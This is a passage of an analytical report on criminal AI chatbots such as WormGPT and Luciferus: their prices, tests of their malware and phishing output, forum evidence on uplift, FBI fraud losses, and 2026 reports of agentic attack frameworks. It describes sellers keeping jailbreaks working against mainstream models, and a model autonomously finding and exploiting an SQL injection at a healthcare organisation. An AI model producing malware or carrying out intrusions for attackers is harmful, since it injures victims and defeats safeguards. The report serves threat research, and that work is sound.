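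Trellix also found a chatbot called DarkGPT advertised in Russian Telegram channels, with three free queries. An earlier DarkGPT had stopped working in January 2024, so either someone revived it or someone else took the name, as happened with WormGPT.

### Prices since 2023

A year of WormGPT 4 cost $175, less than a third of the original WormGPT's price of 550 euros. The monthly price fell less, from 60–100 euros to $50. Some criminal chatbots were cheap from the start, so these drops don't show that the whole market became much cheaper. SOCRadar found a seller offering Evil-GPT for $10 the day after Last shut WormGPT down. In 2026, monthly prices ran from $8 for MessiahGPT to $100 for ApexDev's tool. These are all asking prices, and nobody has published reliable sales figures.

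Sellers also compete with stolen access to ordinary chatbots. Trellix found a buyer on Exploit who paid between 50 cents and $35 for a Claude session cookie, a small file that keeps someone logged in to an account. The price depended on the account's plan and remaining usage allowance. He presumably resold the cookies for more. A service called CheapAI offered access to mainstream models at 65 percent below the official price and promised not to add filters of its own.

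The table compares the main services. "Not reported" means that the researchers who described a service published no test of it.

| Service | First seen or advertised | Price | Model claimed | Likely model | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Custom | Unknown, probably someone else's | Unit 42 obtained emails, a ransom note and two scripts, but reports no run |
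| WormGPT 4 | About 27 September 2025 | $50 a month to $220 for life | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unit 42 obtained an encryption script and a ransom note, but reports no run |
| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Trained from scratch | Unknown | Not reported |
| APEX AI (DarkForums) | First half of 2026 | Not reported | Uncensored, run by the buyer | Unknown | Not reported |
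| APEX-AI (Exploit) | 12 April 2026 | $100 a month | The seller's own | Unknown | Chatbot: not reported. VirusTotal analysed a program it allegedly wrote |
| Luciferus | 24 August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its site | Proprietary, 120 billion parameters | Qwen, with low confidence | Sophos obtained trojan code but did not run it |

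## Whether these services make criminals more capable

WormGPT and its successors will write fraudulent emails and malicious code, but they make a criminal more capable only if he can achieve more with them than with the next best tool available to him. This difference is called uplift.

The next best tool depends on the job. For an email, it is probably a mainstream chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a free open-weight model. For a fake sign-in page, it may be a phishing kit, a package of ready-made pages that criminals sell or share. Someone who wants to take over a computer can use existing malware.

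Suppose a fraudster with poor English wants companies to pay false invoices. He sends a thousand emails in his own words, and two companies pay. If he had polished the emails with either ChatGPT or WormGPT, six would have paid. AI would triple the number of payments, but WormGPT's uplift would be zero because ChatGPT would have worked just as well. If ChatGPT had refused and he had no other help, WormGPT's uplift would be all four extra payments.

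The email is only part of the fraud. The criminal also has to find out who pays the company's bills, write from an address that person will trust, and have a bank account that can't be traced to him. Then he has to move the money before the bank can recall it. A chatbot can advise him on all of this but can't supply the bank account.

### What a buyer might gain

Any good chatbot writes fluently and quickly, so the main advantage a branded service can add is that it doesn't refuse requests. This advantage may have become more valuable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that by late 2024 forum members were struggling to find jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots, and that the ones they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. A seller who keeps a jailbreak working saves customers from having to look for new ones.

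Sellers also advertise privacy, but buyers have to trust them. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study of forum threads in which members worried that these services were logging their requests. Members also argued about the quality of the services, many of which didn't last long.

Low prices are weaker evidence than they seem that these chatbots make criminals more capable. Lin and colleagues point out that the most expensive chatbot they found cost $199 a month, while a piece of malware called the Charybdis Worm cost $399. But the worm is a finished program, while the chatbot writes code that may not work. Older malware is also often free, because its makers give it away once it becomes less effective.

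### What nine services could do in 2023

Lin and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of these services. They tested the 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT and nine of the 14 commercial services they had identified, but not WormGPT. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind the services are obsolete.

The researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements: 21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They put each request to every chatbot three times. They checked whether the code compiled, meaning a computer would accept it as valid, and whether the emails were easy to read. They also scanned the code and websites with VirusTotal and checked the emails with a spam filter called OOPSpam.

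| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Emails that were readable and passed the spam filter | Websites that displayed and went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 0% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 0% | 13% |
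| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Higher prices didn't reliably mean better output. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet EscapeGPT had the best code score and XXXGPT the worst. Only 14 percent of XXXGPT's answers contained any code. The difference probably came from the jailbreaks, and some sellers were evidently selling jailbreaks that worked poorly.

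The free chatbots did about as well as the weaker paid ones. On average, 26 percent of the code from Poe's chatbots compiled, as did 30 percent of the code from FlowGPT's. They refused, on ethical grounds, around half of the requests for a phishing website.

Antivirus scanners missed nearly all the code that compiled. VirusTotal flagged none of EscapeGPT's and one piece of DarkGPT's. Scanners rely partly on recognising known malware, which newly written code doesn't match, but the code might still trigger an alert when someone runs it. Two security professionals reviewed 30 undetected samples and judged 26 malicious, including programs to delete files or steal browser cookies.

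WolfGPT's emails did well against the spam filter because they were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words that the filter checks for. A fraudster could get much of the same benefit by asking any chatbot for short emails.

The services did much worse when the researchers tested whether code worked against a real target. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities in VICIdial, a system for running call centres. Both allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in text that a website passes to its database. The services wrote 50 exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 just printed a description of the vulnerability or downloaded a web page about it.

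The researchers then took 39 exploits that compiled, including 17 for a third vulnerability, and tried their attack text on WebGoat, a training platform with deliberate security holes. Seven succeeded. The services could therefore produce textbook attacks, which are the easiest kind to find for free, but they couldn't adapt them to a particular product.

### Would people fall for the emails?

Lin and colleagues also surveyed 83 people in the United States. Each person judged nine emails from a pool of phishing written by the criminal chatbots, real phishing that predated GPT-3.5, and harmless business messages. They recognised the chatbots' emails as phishing in 78 percent of judgments and the older, human-written ones in 69 percent. They were suspicious in general, and wrongly called nearly 40 percent of the harmless emails phishing. They also recognised phishing websites made by the chatbots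 more often than older ones, at 73 percent against 58 percent.

This suggests that the chatbots wrote worse phishing emails than people did, but the comparison is imperfect. About 77 percent of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details, a payment or something similar. Only 30 percent of the human-written ones did, and most of the rest invited the reader to get in touch or open a document. The chatbots' emails were responses to a handful of requests in advertisements, so a fraudster with a better idea might have got a better email. The survey also hid sender addresses and links, which the chatbots don't provide but real recipients can check.

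AI-written phishing did much better in a later trial that measured clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Recipients clicked the link in 12 percent of the control emails, 54 percent of those written by human experts, 54 percent of those written by AI alone, and 56 percent of those written by AI with a person able to correct its work. About 40 percent of recipients of AI-written emails said the personal details made them trust the message more, compared with about 20 percent of recipients of the experts' emails.

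The trial suggests that AI could make a fraudster who can't write like an expert substantially more capable, while an expert would mainly save time. But it doesn't show any uplift from WormGPT or its rivals, because it didn't compare a criminal service with a mainstream chatbot. Persuading someone to click a link is also very different from persuading them to pay a false invoice.

Trials like this are hard to run ethically, because testing a phishing email realistically means deceiving someone with it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided the problem by asking people how suspicious they found AI-written emails and real phishing emails. This measures how convincing an email looks to someone asked to judge it, but a busy clerk may behave differently.

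### What criminals say and use

If branded services made criminals much more capable, some customers would presumably boast about it. Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 97,895 forum threads about AI and related topics, started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used what they call "Dark AI" to learn hacking or build working tools.

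Forum members mostly asked for free access to these services, speculated about them, or complained that the code was useless without an expert to fix it. At its peak, WormGPT came up in fewer than 25 threads a month, and discussion of such services has declined since early 2024. An earlier study of 160 threads, cited by Hughes and colleagues, also found very little successful use.

Members found mainstream chatbots useful, mainly for ordinary programming. One had tried ten scripts for downloading emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But people who could already program benefited most, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. When one user explained how to get malware past Windows Defender with help from the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts would have little work to do.

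Novices had less use for these tools than one might expect. They could already get ready-made scripts, and many joined the forums as much for company as for knowledge. The clearest uses of AI were in romance scams and in schemes that had always depended on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Professional gangs may talk elsewhere, and a fraudster has good reason to keep a profitable method secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, people would be selling guides and add-ons for them, and they found no such market. This argument is fairly strong for novices, who have to learn their methods somewhere, but weaker for organised groups that train their own members.

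Other evidence suggests that serious users use mainstream models directly. Hughes and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic said espionage groups had used its coding assistant to run common open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate. The trade in stolen Claude accounts on Exploit also suggests demand for mainstream models. A criminal who can get Claude has little reason to pay for a WormGPT of unknown origin.

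### Losses from business email compromise

BEC is the crime that made WormGPT famous, so any effect might show up in companies' BEC losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. The increase since 2022, the year before WormGPT appeared, is about 11 percent, which is roughly what inflation alone would produce.

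Losses from business email compromise (BEC) did not surge after 2023. That doesn't prove AI had no effect, because companies and banks may have become better at stopping fraud while the scam emails improved. The totals also depend on how many victims report their losses, and a few very large thefts can shift them.

The FBI's 2025 report was its first with a section on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports nearly $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud, based on 22,364 complaints. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, only a little over $30 million of that came from business email compromise (BEC), about 1 percent of all BEC losses. That figure includes voice cloning, which WormGPT didn't offer.

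The FBI said that its AI figures could be too low. They almost certainly are for business email compromise (BEC), since victims usually can't tell whether a fraudster or a chatbot wrote an email. Even a victim who correctly suspected AI couldn't know which chatbot the fraudster had used. We therefore can't learn anything about WormGPT in particular from the loss figures, and we can't learn much about AI from them either.

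### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI is now making attackers more capable is recent and concerns hacking rather than emails. On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed to test a company's security with its permission.

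These frameworks run a model's commands and return the results to it, so that it can select the next step. A customer of an ordinary criminal chatbot has to run the code himself and, if it fails, work out why, which is where novices tend to get stuck.

Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and told the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within ninety minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection vulnerability. In 2023, the nine services that Lin and colleagues tested couldn't exploit two such vulnerabilities even when the request named them. The Argentine attack is only one case, described by a company that sells protection against such attacks, but it suggests that models have become much better at exploiting these vulnerabilities.

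Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes NCSC officials as saying that the tools provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could get, but also bring "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that a skilled person could have found by hand, but the tools found them faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so an attacker could try many more targets. The tools also made a lot of noise on the network, which makes them easier to detect for now. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

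Neither Johnson nor Martin reports the number of attacks, and the trend is very new. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The Cambridge forum data ends in December 2025, so Hughes and colleagues could have been right about the period they studied even if AI has since become much more useful to criminals.

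None of this is evidence that WormGPT makes criminals more capable. The NCSC said that attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal API resellers. Open models are among the free substitutes for a branded service. The resellers are harder to classify, because a wrapper like keanu's is also resold access, but a buyer who already has a framework doesn't need the WormGPT brand. Martin lists six frameworks that the NCSC named, and they don't include WormGPT or any of its rivals.
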